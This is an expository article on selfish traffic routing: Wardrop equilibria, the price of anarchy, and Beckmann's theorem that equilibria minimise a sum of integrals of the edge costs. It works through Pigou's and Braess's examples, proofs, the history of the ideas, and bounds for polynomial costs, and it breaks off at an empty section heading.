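# Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy: Wardrop Equilibria as Optima of Transformed Edge Costs

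## The routing model, Wardrop equilibrium and the price of anarchy

Selfish routing is a mathematical model of traffic in which every traveller takes the fastest route through a congested network and ignores the delay this causes others. Economists and road engineers developed it between the 1920s and the 1950s, and transport planners still use it to forecast where cars will go when a city builds or widens a road. Computer scientists later applied it to data networks, with packets in place of cars. The model predicts a traffic pattern called a Wardrop equilibrium, after the British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop. Total travel time is usually higher in this equilibrium than in the best pattern a central planner could impose, and the price of anarchy is the ratio of the first total to the second.

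### Networks, loads and costs

A network consists of nodes, which represent junctions, and edges, which represent one-way roads between them. A two-way street is a pair of edges. Travellers go from an origin node to a destination node, and a network may have many such pairs. Each pair has a demand, the amount of traffic that must make the trip, measured for instance in vehicles per hour. In the basic model, demand stays fixed however congested the roads become. A route is a path of edges from the origin to the destination that visits no node twice.

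A traffic pattern divides the demand of each pair among its routes. The load x_e on an edge e is the total traffic on all routes that use it. The edge cost c_e(x) is the travel time on edge e when its load is x. The model assumes that this time is never negative, changes continuously with the load, and never falls as the load rises. It also assumes that the time on an edge depends only on that edge's load, so a queue on one street does not slow traffic on a street that crosses it. The travel time of a route is the sum of the costs of its edges.

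The social cost, C(x), is the total travel time of all travellers. One way to compute it is route by route: multiply the traffic on each route by the travel time of that route, and add up. The other way is edge by edge:

C(x) = sum over all edges e of x_e c_e(x_e).

Both forms give the same number, because a traveller's time on a route is the sum of the times on its edges. The second form is much easier to use, since a large network has far more routes than edges. *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, cites practical networks with over ten thousand nodes and links, a million origin–destination pairs and a billion routes in use. A social optimum is a pattern that meets the demand at the lowest possible social cost.

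The model is static, with loads as constant rates and the traffic pattern as a steady state. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) remark in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that daily rush-hour commuters probably come closest to reaching this state. They have made the trip often enough to know the alternatives.

The model also treats each traveller as negligibly small, so traffic can split in any proportion, like a fluid, and one unit of it stands for a very large population. This is a mild idealisation for a motorway with thousands of cars an hour. A driver who compares two routes can take the present travel times as fixed, because one more car does not change them. A haulage firm that controlled a tenth of the traffic could not do this, since moving its lorries to the faster road would slow that road down. Game theorists call a game with negligible players nonatomic. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010),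 in *Wardrop Equilibria*, cite a proof by Haurie and Marcotte that the equilibria of a network game with finitely many players approach a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows, which also helps justify the idealisation.

### Wardrop's two principles

To judge a planned road improvement, engineers had to estimate how traffic would divide between the old and new roads. They usually guessed the speeds on the new roads and assigned every vehicle to the quickest route. But speed depends on flow, so the guessed speeds no longer hold once the traffic moves. In 1952, Wardrop addressed this problem by proposing two criteria for determining how the traffic divides.

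Under Wardrop's first criterion, "The journey times on all the routes actually used are equal", and a single vehicle would take longer on any unused route. Under the second, the average journey time is a minimum. Wardrop thought the first criterion quite likely in practice, because traffic might settle into a state where no driver can save time by switching routes. He called the second the most efficient, since it minimises the vehicle-hours spent on the road. He conceded that drivers also care about comfort and the state of the road, but left those factors out as too difficult to allow for. Because demand is fixed, minimising the average time also minimises the total time, so the second criterion describes the social optimum.

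Wardrop worked out both criteria for parallel routes between two points and added only a short paragraph on whole networks, where the same criteria apply to each origin-destination pair. Planners adopted his formulation, but he was not the first to think of the equilibrium. Correa and Stier-Moses trace the idea to Kohl and to the economist Frank Knight, who had already called such a pattern an equilibrium.

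In the modern definition, a traffic pattern is a Wardrop equilibrium if every used route is a fastest route for its origin and destination. Wardrop required unused routes to be slower, but this definition also lets them tie with the used ones, which matters in the simplest example.

### Pigou's two roads

In 1920, the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou compared two roads between the same places. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) gives a version in which one unit of traffic has to get from s to t, and two separate edges join them. The first edge is long but never congested, so its cost is 1 whatever the load. The second is short but narrow, and its cost is x, where x is its load.

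The narrow road never takes longer than 1, even if everybody is on it, and it takes less than 1 if anyone takes the long road, so everybody takes the narrow road. Its load, its travel time and the social cost are then all 1. The long road is empty and also has a travel time of 1, a tie that Wardrop's wording would have excluded.

A planner can do better. If y units take the narrow road and 1 − y take the long one, the social cost is

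y · y + (1 − y) · 1 = y² − y + 1,

which is lowest at y = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half of the travellers still need 1 unit of time, as before, and the other half now need only 1/2. Nobody has lost anything. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

The optimum does not last if travellers choose their own routes, because those on the long road see that the narrow one takes half the time and switch to it. If a small group of size ε switches, its members save 1/2 each, or ε/2 in total. They also raise the load on the narrow road by ε, which delays the half unit of traffic already there by ε each, or ε/2 in total. The gain and loss cancel at this point. With every further switch the loss is larger than the gain, but travellers keep switching because they experience only the gain.

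### Braess's network

Building more road does not always remedy the kind of inefficiency seen in Pigou's example, as the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968. In the usual simplified form of his example, one unit of traffic travels from s to t through a network with two other nodes, v and w. The upper route runs through v, with cost x from s to v and cost 1 from v to t. The lower route runs through w, with cost 1 from s to w and cost x from w to t. The two routes are equally good, so half of the traffic takes each, and everyone's travel cost is 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. This equilibrium is also the social optimum.

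Now the authorities add a link from v to w with cost 0. At first, a driver who takes the new route, from s to v to w to t, has a cost of only 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1. Others follow, because going from s to w through v costs at most 1, which is never worse than the direct edge, and the same holds for going from v to t through w. In the end everybody uses the new route, both congestible edges carry the full unit of traffic, and each driver's cost is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. No driver gains by switching back, because each old route now also costs 1 + 1 = 2.

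The new link does not change the optimum. If z units take the new route and the rest divide evenly between the old ones, the social cost is 3/2 + z²/2, which is lowest when nobody uses the link. The new equilibrium is therefore 4/3 times as costly as the optimum, the same ratio as in Pigou's example. A new road can never make the optimum worse, since a planner can leave it empty.

Braess's original example, translated into English by Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) in *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, is less extreme but closer to a real road map. The two congestible edges cost 10x, the other two cost 50 + x, and the link costs 10 + x. With 6 units of traffic, each driver's travel time is 83 without the link. With the link, the traffic splits into three streams of 2 units and the time rises to 92. Whether the link does harm depends on the amount of traffic. With 2 units it cuts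 the time from 61 to 52, and with 20 units nobody uses it and the time is 160 either way. On the web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess calls the effect counterintuitive but "not a real paradox", because an equilibrium and an optimum are different things.

### The cost of a real road

The costs x and 1 make for easy arithmetic, but no real road behaves quite like either. Road engineers mostly use the BPR formula, which the US Bureau of Public Roads set out in its *Traffic assignment manual for application with a large high speed computer* (1964):

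T = T₀ [1 + 0.15 (volume / practical capacity)⁴].

Here T₀ is the travel time on the empty road, and volume is what the routing model calls load. In the notation of edge costs this is a + b x⁴. The manual's worked example is a one-mile link with a practical capacity of 32,000 vehicles a day, on which traffic at that capacity moves at 40 miles an hour. The mile then takes 1.50 minutes, against 1.31 minutes on the empty road. At 50,000 vehicles a day the formula gives 2.48 minutes, or about 24 miles an hour. The fourth power makes the curve almost flat at first and then steep. At half the practical capacity the delay is under 1 per cent of the empty-road time, while at twice the practical capacity the trip takes 3.4 times as long as on the empty road.

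The BPR formula is a convenient fit, but it is inaccurate on the most congested roads. Richard Dowling and Alexander Skabardonis fitted several candidate formulas to measurements on signalised streets in Los Angeles, in work summarised in a National Academies Press volume. When demand exceeded the capacity of the intersection at the end of a street, their fitted BPR curve gave less delay than queueing theory predicts. Planners still use the formula, and it appears in Bay Area Metro's *Volume Delay Functions (VDFs) in TM2PY*, part of the documentation of the San Francisco region's travel model.

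### The price of anarchy

For one network with given demands and edge costs, the price of anarchy is the social cost of the Wardrop equilibrium divided by that of the social optimum. It is never below 1. It is 4/3 for Pigou's roads, and for Braess's simplified network it is 1 before the link opens and 4/3 afterwards. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in 1956 that an equilibrium always exists and that any two equilibria of the same network have the same edge costs. Every traveller therefore needs the same time in both, so their social costs are equal and the ratio is well defined. If the optimum has zero cost, so does every equilibrium, and the ratio is 1 by convention.

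The price of anarchy can also refer to a class of networks, such as all those with linear edge costs ax + b. It is then the least upper bound on the ratios of the networks in the class, since the ratios may approach a value that no single network attains. Unlike the ratio for one network with given traffic, this bound covers networks nobody has measured, though it may be far too pessimistic about any one of them. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the bound for linear costs is 4/3, which a network of two parallel roads can already reach.

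The price of anarchy comes from computer science. In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) asked how much performance the internet loses because no authority coordinates its users. Theorists already had ways to measure the loss from too little information or computing power, and they proposed a ratio for the loss from too little coordination. Their model, unlike Wardrop's, has a finite number of agents who share a few parallel links and may choose among them at random, and its social cost is the expected traffic on the busiest link. Such a game can have several equilibria, so they compared the worst one with the optimum. With two identical links the ratio is at most 3/2. They called it the coordination ratio. Papadimitriou introduced the phrase "price of anarchy" in a 2001 paper, and the older term had faded from use by the time the journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria*,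 appeared in 2009. Roughgarden and Tardos applied the ratio to Wardrop's model, where it makes no difference which equilibrium is compared with the optimum.

The price of anarchy compares the social cost of an equilibrium, in which each traveller minimises only their own travel time, with the lowest possible social cost. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten also proved that a traffic pattern is a Wardrop equilibrium exactly when it minimises a certain sum over the edges of the network. This sum differs from the total travel time, because it is lowest when Pigou's long road is empty and when Braess's drivers all take time 2, though they could have taken 3/2. It remains to explain what the sum is and how travellers who never compute it reach its minimum.

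## How an equilibrium becomes the optimum of transformed costs

A Wardrop equilibrium and a social optimum satisfy almost the same condition, and comparing the two conditions shows which sum an equilibrium minimises.

### The condition for an optimum

The travellers on an edge with load x spend a total time of x c(x) on it. As the load grows, this total grows at the rate

m(x) = c(x) + x c'(x),

which is the marginal cost of the edge. The first term is the travel time of an extra traveller, and the second is the delay which that traveller causes to the traffic already there. The marginal cost of a route is the sum of the marginal costs of its edges.

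Suppose a planner moves a small amount of traffic, ε, from one route to another with the same origin and destination. The move saves ε times the marginal cost of the first route and adds ε times the marginal cost of the second, so the total cost falls whenever the first route has the higher marginal cost. In an optimum, therefore, no used route has a higher marginal cost than another route with the same origin and destination.

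The converse assumes that x c(x) is convex on every edge, which means that the marginal cost never falls as the load rises. Each further unit of traffic that a planner moves in the same direction then saves no more than the one before, so if no small move lowers the total cost, no large one does either.

Wardrop's condition has the same form, with travel time in place of marginal cost. No used route takes longer than any other route between the same origin and destination. Roughgarden and Tardos point out that the two conditions differ only in the term x c'(x), which a planner counts and a selfish traveller ignores.

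Take two parallel roads with costs x² and 2 + x, and let 4 units of traffic travel on them. With 2 units on each road, both take time 4, so this is the equilibrium, and the social cost is 4 · 4 = 16. The marginal costs are 3x² and 2 + 2x, which here come to 12 and 6. Moving a little traffic from the first road to the second would save total time at a rate of 6 per unit moved, although the movers themselves would gain nothing. The planner stops where the marginal costs are equal. With x units on the first road, this means

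3x² = 2 + 2(4 − x),

and the positive solution is x ≈ 1.52. The optimal loads are therefore about 1.52 and 2.48. The social cost is then about 14.62, and the price of anarchy is 16/14.62, or about 1.094.

### The averaged cost

Since the two conditions have the same form, an equilibrium for the cost c is also an optimum for some other cost g, as long as c is the marginal cost of g. The derivative of x g(x) must then equal c(x). Integrating from 0 to x gives

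x g(x) = the integral of c from 0 to x.

Adding a constant to the right-hand side would not change the derivative, but an empty road would then have a positive total cost. Dividing by x gives the averaged cost,

ĉ(x) = (1/x) times the integral of c from 0 to x.

The transformed cost of an edge at load x is the mean of its travel times at all loads between 0 and x. It is never greater than c(x), the travel time at load x, because travel time never decreases as load increases.

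For the two example roads the averaged costs are x²/3 and 2 + x/2. If these were the real travel times, a planner would minimise

x · x²/3 + (4 − x) · (2 + (4 − x)/2) = x³/3 + x²/2 − 6x + 16.

The derivative is x² + x − 6 = (x − 2)(x + 3), which is zero at x = 2. A planner who faced the averaged costs would therefore send 2 units down each road, the same split that selfish travellers reach under the original costs.

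### Beckmann's theorem

On a whole network, the total averaged cost is the sum of x_e ĉ_e(x_e) over all edges, and the factor x_e cancels the division by x_e in the average. What remains is the Beckmann objective:

Φ(x) = sum over all edges e of the integral of c_e from 0 to x_e.

A load pattern is feasible if it meets the demand. By Beckmann's theorem, if the costs are continuous and nondecreasing, a feasible pattern is a Wardrop equilibrium exactly when no feasible pattern has a lower Φ. One proof uses an inequality that is useful in its own right.

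Take a feasible pattern x and freeze every edge at its present travel time c_e(x_e). At these frozen times, another feasible pattern y has a total cost equal to the sum of c_e(x_e) y_e. If x is an equilibrium, all its travellers are already on routes that are fastest at the frozen times, so no other pattern has a lower total. If x is not an equilibrium, some travellers are on a slower route than they need be, and moving them to a faster one lowers the frozen total. So x is an equilibrium exactly when

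sum over all edges e of c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e) ≥ 0 for every feasible pattern y.

This is the equilibrium inequality, which Michael Smith published in 1979, according to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004). In the example, both roads take time 4 at the equilibrium, so every split of the 4 units has the same frozen total of 16, and the inequality holds with equality. A third road that always took time 5 would raise the frozen total by 1 for every unit moved onto it.

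The next step connects the inequality to Φ. When the load on an edge rises from x_e to y_e, the integral of c_e grows by the area under the cost curve between the two loads. The curve is at least as high as c_e(x_e) throughout, so the area is at least c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e). When the load falls, the integral loses an area under a part of the curve no higher than c_e(x_e), so it loses at most c_e(x_e)(x_e − y_e). In both cases the integral changes by at least c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e), and adding up the edges gives

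Φ(y) − Φ(x) ≥ sum over all edges e of c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e).

If x is an equilibrium, the right-hand side is at least 0, so no feasible pattern has a lower Φ than x.

For the converse, suppose that x minimises Φ, and let y be any other feasible pattern. Moving a small part of the way from x towards y gives another feasible pattern, since a mixture of two patterns that meet the demand also meets it. At the start of this move, Φ changes at a rate equal to the sum of c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e) over all edges, because the derivative of the integral of c_e is c_e. This rate cannot be negative, or a small step would take Φ below its minimum. The equilibrium inequality therefore holds, so x is an equilibrium. This inequality is the first-order condition for a minimum of Φ.

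The proof uses only that the cost of a choice is the sum of the costs of its parts, and that the cost of each part depends on how many people use it, so the choices need not be routes on a road map. Fujishige, Goemans and colleagues (2017), in *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox*, state the theorem for a general class of games with negligible players, each of whom picks a set of resources, such as a tree of cables that connects every node of a telecommunication network.

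### Existence and uniqueness

Beckmann's theorem implies that an equilibrium exists, which Wardrop's definition alone does not guarantee. Without the theorem, travellers might conceivably keep switching roads forever, with a faster alternative always open to someone. Φ is continuous, and the feasible patterns form a closed and bounded set, so Φ reaches its minimum at some feasible pattern. By the theorem, that pattern is an equilibrium.

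The equilibrium inequality also shows how much two equilibria of the same network can differ. Let x and y both be equilibria. Write down the inequality for x with y as the alternative, then the one for y with x as the alternative, and add them:

sum over all edges e of (c_e(x_e) − c_e(y_e))(y_e − x_e) ≥ 0.

No term of this sum can be positive, because the higher of an edge's two loads never gives the lower cost. Every term must therefore be 0, so on each edge the two loads or the two costs are equal. Equal loads give equal costs, so edge costs are the same in all equilibria. The social cost is then also the same, and a network with given demands has a single price of anarchy.

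Different equilibria can put different loads on a road if its cost is constant. For example, if two parallel roads both take time 1 at any load, every split between them is an equilibrium. With strictly increasing costs, the loads are unique, so a planner can predict how busy each road will be. The number of travellers on each route may still differ between equilibria. Suppose one unit of traffic passes through two stages, each with two identical parallel roads. At equilibrium, every road carries half a unit. The loads are the same whether all travellers stay on the same side for both stages or all switch sides between them.

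If some edge cost decreases over part of its range, an equilibrium still exists, because the proof that a minimum of Φ is an equilibrium uses only continuity. The proof that every equilibrium minimises Φ requires nondecreasing costs. Without that condition, there may be other equilibria that do not minimise Φ, and their social costs may differ.

### Averaged and marginal costs as inverses

Averaging a cost function and taking its marginal cost are inverse operations. The marginal cost of ĉ is c by construction. In the other direction, the marginal cost m is the derivative of x c(x), so its integral from 0 to x is x c(x), and dividing by x gives c(x). Averaging 3x² gives x², and averaging again gives x²/3. Averaging 2 + 2x twice gives 2 + x and then 2 + x/2. Each step multiplies a monomial cost by a constant, but for 2 + 2x it halves the slope and keeps the constant term.

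The Beckmann objective for the marginal costs m_e(x) = c_e(x) + x c_e'(x) is the sum of x_e c_e(x_e), which is the social cost. By Beckmann's theorem, the optimum for c is therefore the equilibrium for m. A toll of x c_e'(x) on every edge can lead selfish travellers to the optimum because it raises the cost of each edge from c_e to m_e.

The theorem applies in this direction only if m never decreases, that is, only if x c(x) is convex. For the averaged costs, x ĉ(x) is always convex because its slope is c(x), which never decreases by assumption. Any Wardrop equilibrium in the model is therefore an optimum for the averaged costs, but an equilibrium for the marginal costs may not be an optimum for c.

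An equilibrium for the marginal cost m can fail to minimize the social cost. Suppose that the travel time on a road equals its load up to a load of 1 and stays at 1 from then on. The marginal cost is then 2x below a load of 1 and 1 above it. Let 4 units of traffic use two such roads. If they split evenly, both marginal costs are 1, so the pattern is an equilibrium for m, and its social cost is 4. With half a unit on one road and 3.5 on the other, both marginal costs are again 1, but the social cost is 0.25 + 3.5 = 3.75. Starting from the even split, moving up to one unit from one road to the other leaves the total time unchanged, so a planner would have to move more than one unit to reduce it.

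Such costs are unusual for roads. If c is convex, as in the BPR formula, then x c(x) is also convex, and both directions hold.

### What the Beckmann objective measures

The Beckmann objective has the same unit as the social cost (for instance, vehicle-hours) but is much harder to interpret. Boyce (2005), in *Insights into the Why, How and When of the Traffic Network Equilibrium*, notes that the sum of integrals appeared in the 1956 book "with no interpretation or comment".

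Travellers can reach the minimum of Φ without computing it. When a small amount of traffic ε switches from a route that takes time a to a route that takes time b, Φ changes by ε(b − a), which is the total change in the switchers' own travel time. The delay they cause to others is not included, and any edges the two routes share cancel out. So Φ falls whenever a few travellers switch to a faster route, and it stops falling only when nobody can gain by switching. Game theorists call a function with this property a potential, by analogy with potential energy in physics, which falls as a ball rolls downhill. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten made a similar comparison in a passage quoted by Boyce and colleagues, which describes the equilibria of mechanics as solutions to extremum problems and adds that this had led to "some speculation about nature's grand design".

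In the two-road example, suppose a planner imposes the optimum and then lets travellers choose for themselves. At the optimum, the first road takes 2.32 and the second 4.48, so travellers switch to the first road until each road carries 2 units. As they switch, Φ falls and the social cost rises.

| | Optimum | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Loads | 1.52 and 2.48 | 2 and 2 |
| Travel times | 2.32 and 4.48 | 4 and 4 |
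| Marginal costs | 6.95 and 6.95 | 12 and 6 |
| Averaged costs | 0.77 and 3.24 | 1.33 and 3 |
| Φ | 9.20 | 8.67 |
| Social cost | 14.62 | 16 |

The argument holds only for small moves. If all 2.48 units on the second road switched at once, the first road would take time 16, and Φ would rise to 21.33.

Φ can also be read as the sum of the travel times that travellers would record if they joined each road one after another and each wrote down the travel time at the moment of joining. On each road, these times add up to the integral of the edge cost. On the first road at equilibrium, they rise from 0 to 4 and add up to 8/3. The actual total is 8, because later travellers also slow those who joined earlier, so everyone takes 4. Over both roads, Φ is 26/3, or about 8.67, and the social cost is 16. Φ never exceeds the social cost, and the two are equal only if the travel time on each edge would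 be the same at every lower load.

Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games over the*, extend this reading from single edges to whole networks. They prove that as demand between two places increases, the minimum of Φ grows at a rate equal to the equilibrium travel time between them. If demand in the example grows gradually from 0 to 4 while the travellers keep adjusting, the newcomers' equilibrium travel times when they join again add up to 26/3. At a demand of 4, the minimum of Φ grows at a rate of 4, the travel time of one more traveller. The social cost of the equilibrium grows at a rate of 7.2, because the newcomers also slow everyone else down.

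Φ therefore does not measure anyone's welfare, and a planner who used it to compare road schemes would go wrong. Adding a road never raises the minimum of Φ, because every old traffic pattern remains feasible. In Braess's network, adding the free link lowers the minimum from 5/4 to 1 but raises every driver's travel time from 3/2 to 2.

### From the 1956 book to algorithms

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten reached these results in the same order as this section, from the optimum to the equilibrium. They worked at the Cowles Commission, an economics institute then at the University of Chicago, on a project financed by the RAND Corporation. According to Boyce, who read their discussion papers and letters, Beckmann and McGuire were studying the planner's problem by August 1952. They already knew that marginal costs are equal on all used routes of an optimum, and that tolls could produce such a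 pattern.

Beckmann and McGuire (1955) outlined traffic equilibrium in words in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, and Boyce lists a version from October 1953. They said a network is in equilibrium when drivers' choices and traffic conditions are consistent. Suppose 600 vehicles an hour use a road at 30 miles an hour. If 700 drivers find the road worth taking at that speed, traffic grows and the speed falls. If only 500 do, the speed rises. The road is in equilibrium only if exactly 600 choose it. They also stated that a stable equilibrium exists when demand does not increase with cost, but left the mathematics for elsewhere. *Traffic Quarterly* promptly rejected the paper.

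Boyce found an abstract from December 1953 in which Beckmann seems to understand the problem but not yet to have found the right formulation. The manuscript was complete by May 1954. RAND issued it as a report, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955), and Yale University Press published it as a book in 1956. Its chapter on equilibrium sets up the minimisation problem, uses it to prove that an equilibrium exists, and shows that the loads are unique when costs strictly increase and demand strictly decreases. The next chapter treats the optimum. Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, argues that this work was evidently the first in which economists formulated a new problem with the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the general conditions for an optimum under constraints, which were then only a few years old.

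The 1956 theorem is more general than the one above, because it lets demand depend on travel time. Its objective has a second term, which subtracts the total time that travellers would have been willing to spend. With fixed demand, this term is constant and drops out. Boyce and colleagues note that the book discusses fixed demand but does not formulate that version of the equilibrium problem mathematically. Boyce found nine reviews, and none of the reviewers recognised the formulation's significance.

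The book also had no method for finding the minimum on a large network, since the three thought computers were not ready for it. In their earlier paper, Beckmann and McGuire had suggested finding the quickest routes at the present speeds, putting the traffic on them, working out the new speeds, and repeating until nothing changes. They believed that the existence of an equilibrium ensured that this process would end, at least after a modest change to the network. But it can go on forever, as the two-road example shows. The empty roads take 0 and 2, so all 4 units go to the first road. The times become 16 and 2, so all the traffic moves to the second road. The times are then 0 and 6, so everyone returns to the first road and the cycle repeats.

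Stella Dafermos and Frederick Sparrow filled this gap in 1969 with algorithms for both the equilibrium and the optimum on networks of any shape, and they proved that the computed patterns converge. Transport researchers still use their terms "user-optimized" and "system-optimizing" for Wardrop's two criteria. Roughgarden and Tardos credit them with a second proof that equilibria exist.

In 1975, LeBlanc and colleagues proposed a method that fixes Beckmann and McGuire's earlier procedure. It finds the quickest routes in the same way but moves only part of the traffic to them, choosing the fraction that minimizes Φ. With all 4 units on the first road, it moves half of them to the second and reaches the equilibrium in one step.

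On a real network, the Frank–Wolfe method needs many steps, and the equilibrium inequality provides a test for when to stop. The test measures how much total time travellers would save if everyone were on a quickest route, with travel times held at their current values. This difference is zero only at an equilibrium, and by the inequality between Φ and the frozen costs, Φ is at most this far above its minimum. The method tends to zigzag near the minimum, but Correa and Stier-Moses reported in 2010 that most commercial traffic software used it.

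## Monomial and polynomial costs

Averaging a cost function usually changes its shape. A monomial cost a x^d, where d is any power from 0 upwards, keeps its shape. Its integral from 0 to x is a x^(d+1)/(d + 1), and dividing by x gives the averaged cost

ĉ(x) = a x^d / (d + 1).

The marginal cost is the derivative of a x^(d+1), which is

m(x) = (d + 1) a x^d.

For a monomial cost of degree d, averaging divides the cost by d + 1, and taking the marginal cost multiplies it by d + 1. For x⁴ the factor is 5. For a constant cost (d = 0) the factor is 1, so the averaged and marginal costs both equal the original cost.

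Both operations multiply each term of a polynomial by a factor that depends on its power. For example, the BPR cost a + b x⁴ has the averaged cost a + b x⁴/5 and the marginal cost a + 5b x⁴. All the inefficiency that polynomial costs can produce comes from the factors differing between terms.

### One power on every edge

Suppose that every edge of a network has a cost a_e x^d with the same power d, while the coefficients a_e may differ. The Beckmann objective is then the social cost divided by d + 1:

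Φ(x) = C(x) / (d + 1).

A pattern that minimises one of these also minimises the other, so by Beckmann's theorem every equilibrium is a social optimum and the price of anarchy is 1. This holds for any network shape, any number of origins and destinations, and any demand.

Suppose two parallel roads have costs x² and 4x² and a total demand of 3. At equilibrium the costs are equal, so x² = 4(3 − x)², which gives loads of 2 and 1 and a cost of 4 on each road. A planner equalises the marginal costs instead, so 3x² = 12(3 − x)². The factor 3 cancels, and the loads are again 2 and 1, with a marginal cost of 12 on each road. The social cost is 3 · 4 = 12, which is three times the potential Φ = 8/3 + 4/3 = 4.

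Travellers on these roads still delay each other considerably. For a monomial cost a x^d, the total delay x c'(x) that one traveller causes to the others is d · a x^d, which is d times the traveller's own time, or four times on an x⁴ road. But this multiple is the same on every edge, and so on every route, so the fastest route for a traveller is also the one that delays others least. A toll equal to that delay would multiply the cost of every route by d + 1 and change nobody's choice.

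For d = 1, Roughgarden and Tardos give this result as a corollary and say it is implicit in the 1969 work of Dafermos and Sparrow. They add that this case also arises in the study of electrical networks. There the load corresponds to a current and a_e to a resistance, so the social cost, the sum of a_e x_e², is the heat the currents produce.

If demand doubles everywhere, every load doubles and every travel time is multiplied by 2^d, so traffic divides in the same proportions at any level of demand. With a demand of 6, the two roads above carry 4 and 2. Braess's effect also cannot occur if a new road's cost has the same power as the others. The equilibrium is optimal, and adding a road never raises the optimal total travel time. With a single origin and destination, the new road slows nobody down, since everyone's time is the same share of the total.

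The price of anarchy can be close to 1 even when the powers do not match exactly. Wu and Möhring (2020), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PoA in non-atomic congestion games*, proved that small changes in a network's costs and demands change its price of anarchy only a little. If the slopes of the costs are bounded over the relevant loads, a small change of size δ moves the price of anarchy by at most a constant times √δ, where the constant depends on the network.

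### Why only monomials behave this way

The argument above needs a cost that is proportional to its own average, and a short calculation shows that only monomials qualify. Let ĉ(x) = k c(x) at every load, for some constant k. Multiplying by x gives

the integral of c from 0 to x = k x c(x),

and differentiating both sides gives c(x) = k c(x) + k x c'(x). Rearranged, this is

c'(x) / c(x) = d / x, where d = (1 − k)/k.

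The left-hand side is the derivative of ln c(x) and the right-hand side is the derivative of d ln x. The two logarithms therefore differ by a constant, so c(x) = a x^d. Solving for k gives k = 1/(d + 1), the factor found above. The power d need not be a whole number, but it cannot be negative if the cost never falls.

Any smooth cost c that is not a monomial leads to some loss in some network, even if every road has the same cost up to a scale factor. For such a cost, the ratio x c'(x)/c(x) differs between some two loads u and v. Suppose u + v units travel over two parallel roads with costs c(x) and k c(x), where k = c(u)/c(v). At equilibrium, the first road carries u and the second carries v, because these loads make the travel times equal. But travellers on the two roads impose different delays on others, so a planner could reduce total travel time by moving a few of them.

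Optimal routing may improve only slightly on the equilibrium. For c(x) = 2 + x with u = 2 and v = 1, the roads cost 2 + x and 4/3 · (2 + x). At equilibrium each road costs 4, for a social cost of 12. The optimal routing moves about a seventh of a unit of traffic from the first road to the second, which lowers the social cost to 11.95.

### Constant terms

Real roads take some time even when they are empty, so a realistic cost has a constant term. The equilibrium is still optimal if the constants add up to the same amount on every route between the same origin and destination. Let the costs be a_e x^d + b_e, and let the b_e on each route from s to t sum to B. The constant terms then add B times the demand from s to t to both the social cost and Φ, whatever routes the travellers take. The rest of Φ equals the rest of the social cost divided by d + 1, so the same traffic pattern minimises both.

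Braess's network meets this condition only before the new link is added. The constants sum to 1 on each old route but to 0 on the new one. In Braess's original version, they sum to 50 on each old route and 10 on the new one.

Pigou's two roads, with costs 1 and x, are the plainest case of unequal constants. Their marginal costs are 1 and 2x, so the transformation doubles one cost and leaves the other alone. The loss shrinks steadily as the constants move together. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, add a constant c between 0 and 1 to the narrow road, so that the costs are 1 and x + c. With one unit of traffic, 1 − c units take the narrow road at equilibrium and everyone needs time 1. A planner would send only half as many, (1 − c)/2, and the ratio is

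4 / ((1 + c)(3 − c)).

This ratio is Pigou's 4/3 at c = 0. It falls to 16/15, about 1.067, at c = 1/2, where the long road takes twice as long as the empty narrow one, and to 1 at c = 1.

Constant terms also matter less in heavy traffic, because the congestion terms are then much larger. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) proved in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* that with polynomial costs the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic grows.

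### A bound from the averaged costs

When the constants or the powers differ, the equilibrium is no longer the optimum, but Beckmann's theorem still limits the gap between the two. If the averaged costs are close to the actual ones, the equilibrium should be nearly optimal for the actual costs too.

To make this precise, let α be a number such that c_e(x_e) ≤ α ĉ_e(x_e) on every edge, where x is the equilibrium. Let y be a social optimum. Then

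C(x) ≤ α Φ(x) ≤ α Φ(y) ≤ α C(y),

and the price of anarchy is at most α. The step from C(x) to α Φ(x) is the assumption, multiplied by the load and added up over the edges. The other two steps hold because the equilibrium minimises Φ and because Φ never exceeds the social cost.

Roughgarden and Tardos published this argument in 2001. They stated the assumption for all loads, though the proof uses it only at the equilibrium loads. For a polynomial cost c of degree d with nonnegative coefficients, the argument gives a bound of d + 1, because averaging divides each term by at most d + 1 and so the averaged cost is at least c/(d + 1). For linear costs the bound is 2. Roughgarden and Tardos believed that even this bound was new, although everything in the proof had been available since the 1956 book. Transport researchers had computed equilibria and optima for decades but had apparently not looked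 for a bound on the ratio of their costs.

The bound improves if the costs have no low powers. Suppose that every term of every cost has a power between q and d. Averaging then divides each term by at least q + 1, so the total averaged cost of the optimum is at most C(y)/(q + 1), and the price of anarchy is at most

(d + 1) / (q + 1).

For example, if the powers range from q = 2 to d = 4, the bound is 5/3. When q = d, the bound is 1, which is the same-power theorem. If the costs may contain constant terms, then q = 0 and the bound is again d + 1.

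The chain of inequalities also gives a lower bound on the cost of the social optimum that does not involve α, because Φ(x) ≤ C(y) means that the minimum of Φ is never above that cost. A planner whose software has found the equilibrium, and with it the minimum of Φ, can therefore bound the cost of any routing scheme from below without computing the optimum. On the roads x² and 2 + x with 4 units of traffic, the bound is 8.67 and the equilibrium costs 16, so no scheme could cut total travel time by more than 46 per cent. The optimum cuts it by 9 per cent.

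### How much the bound gives away

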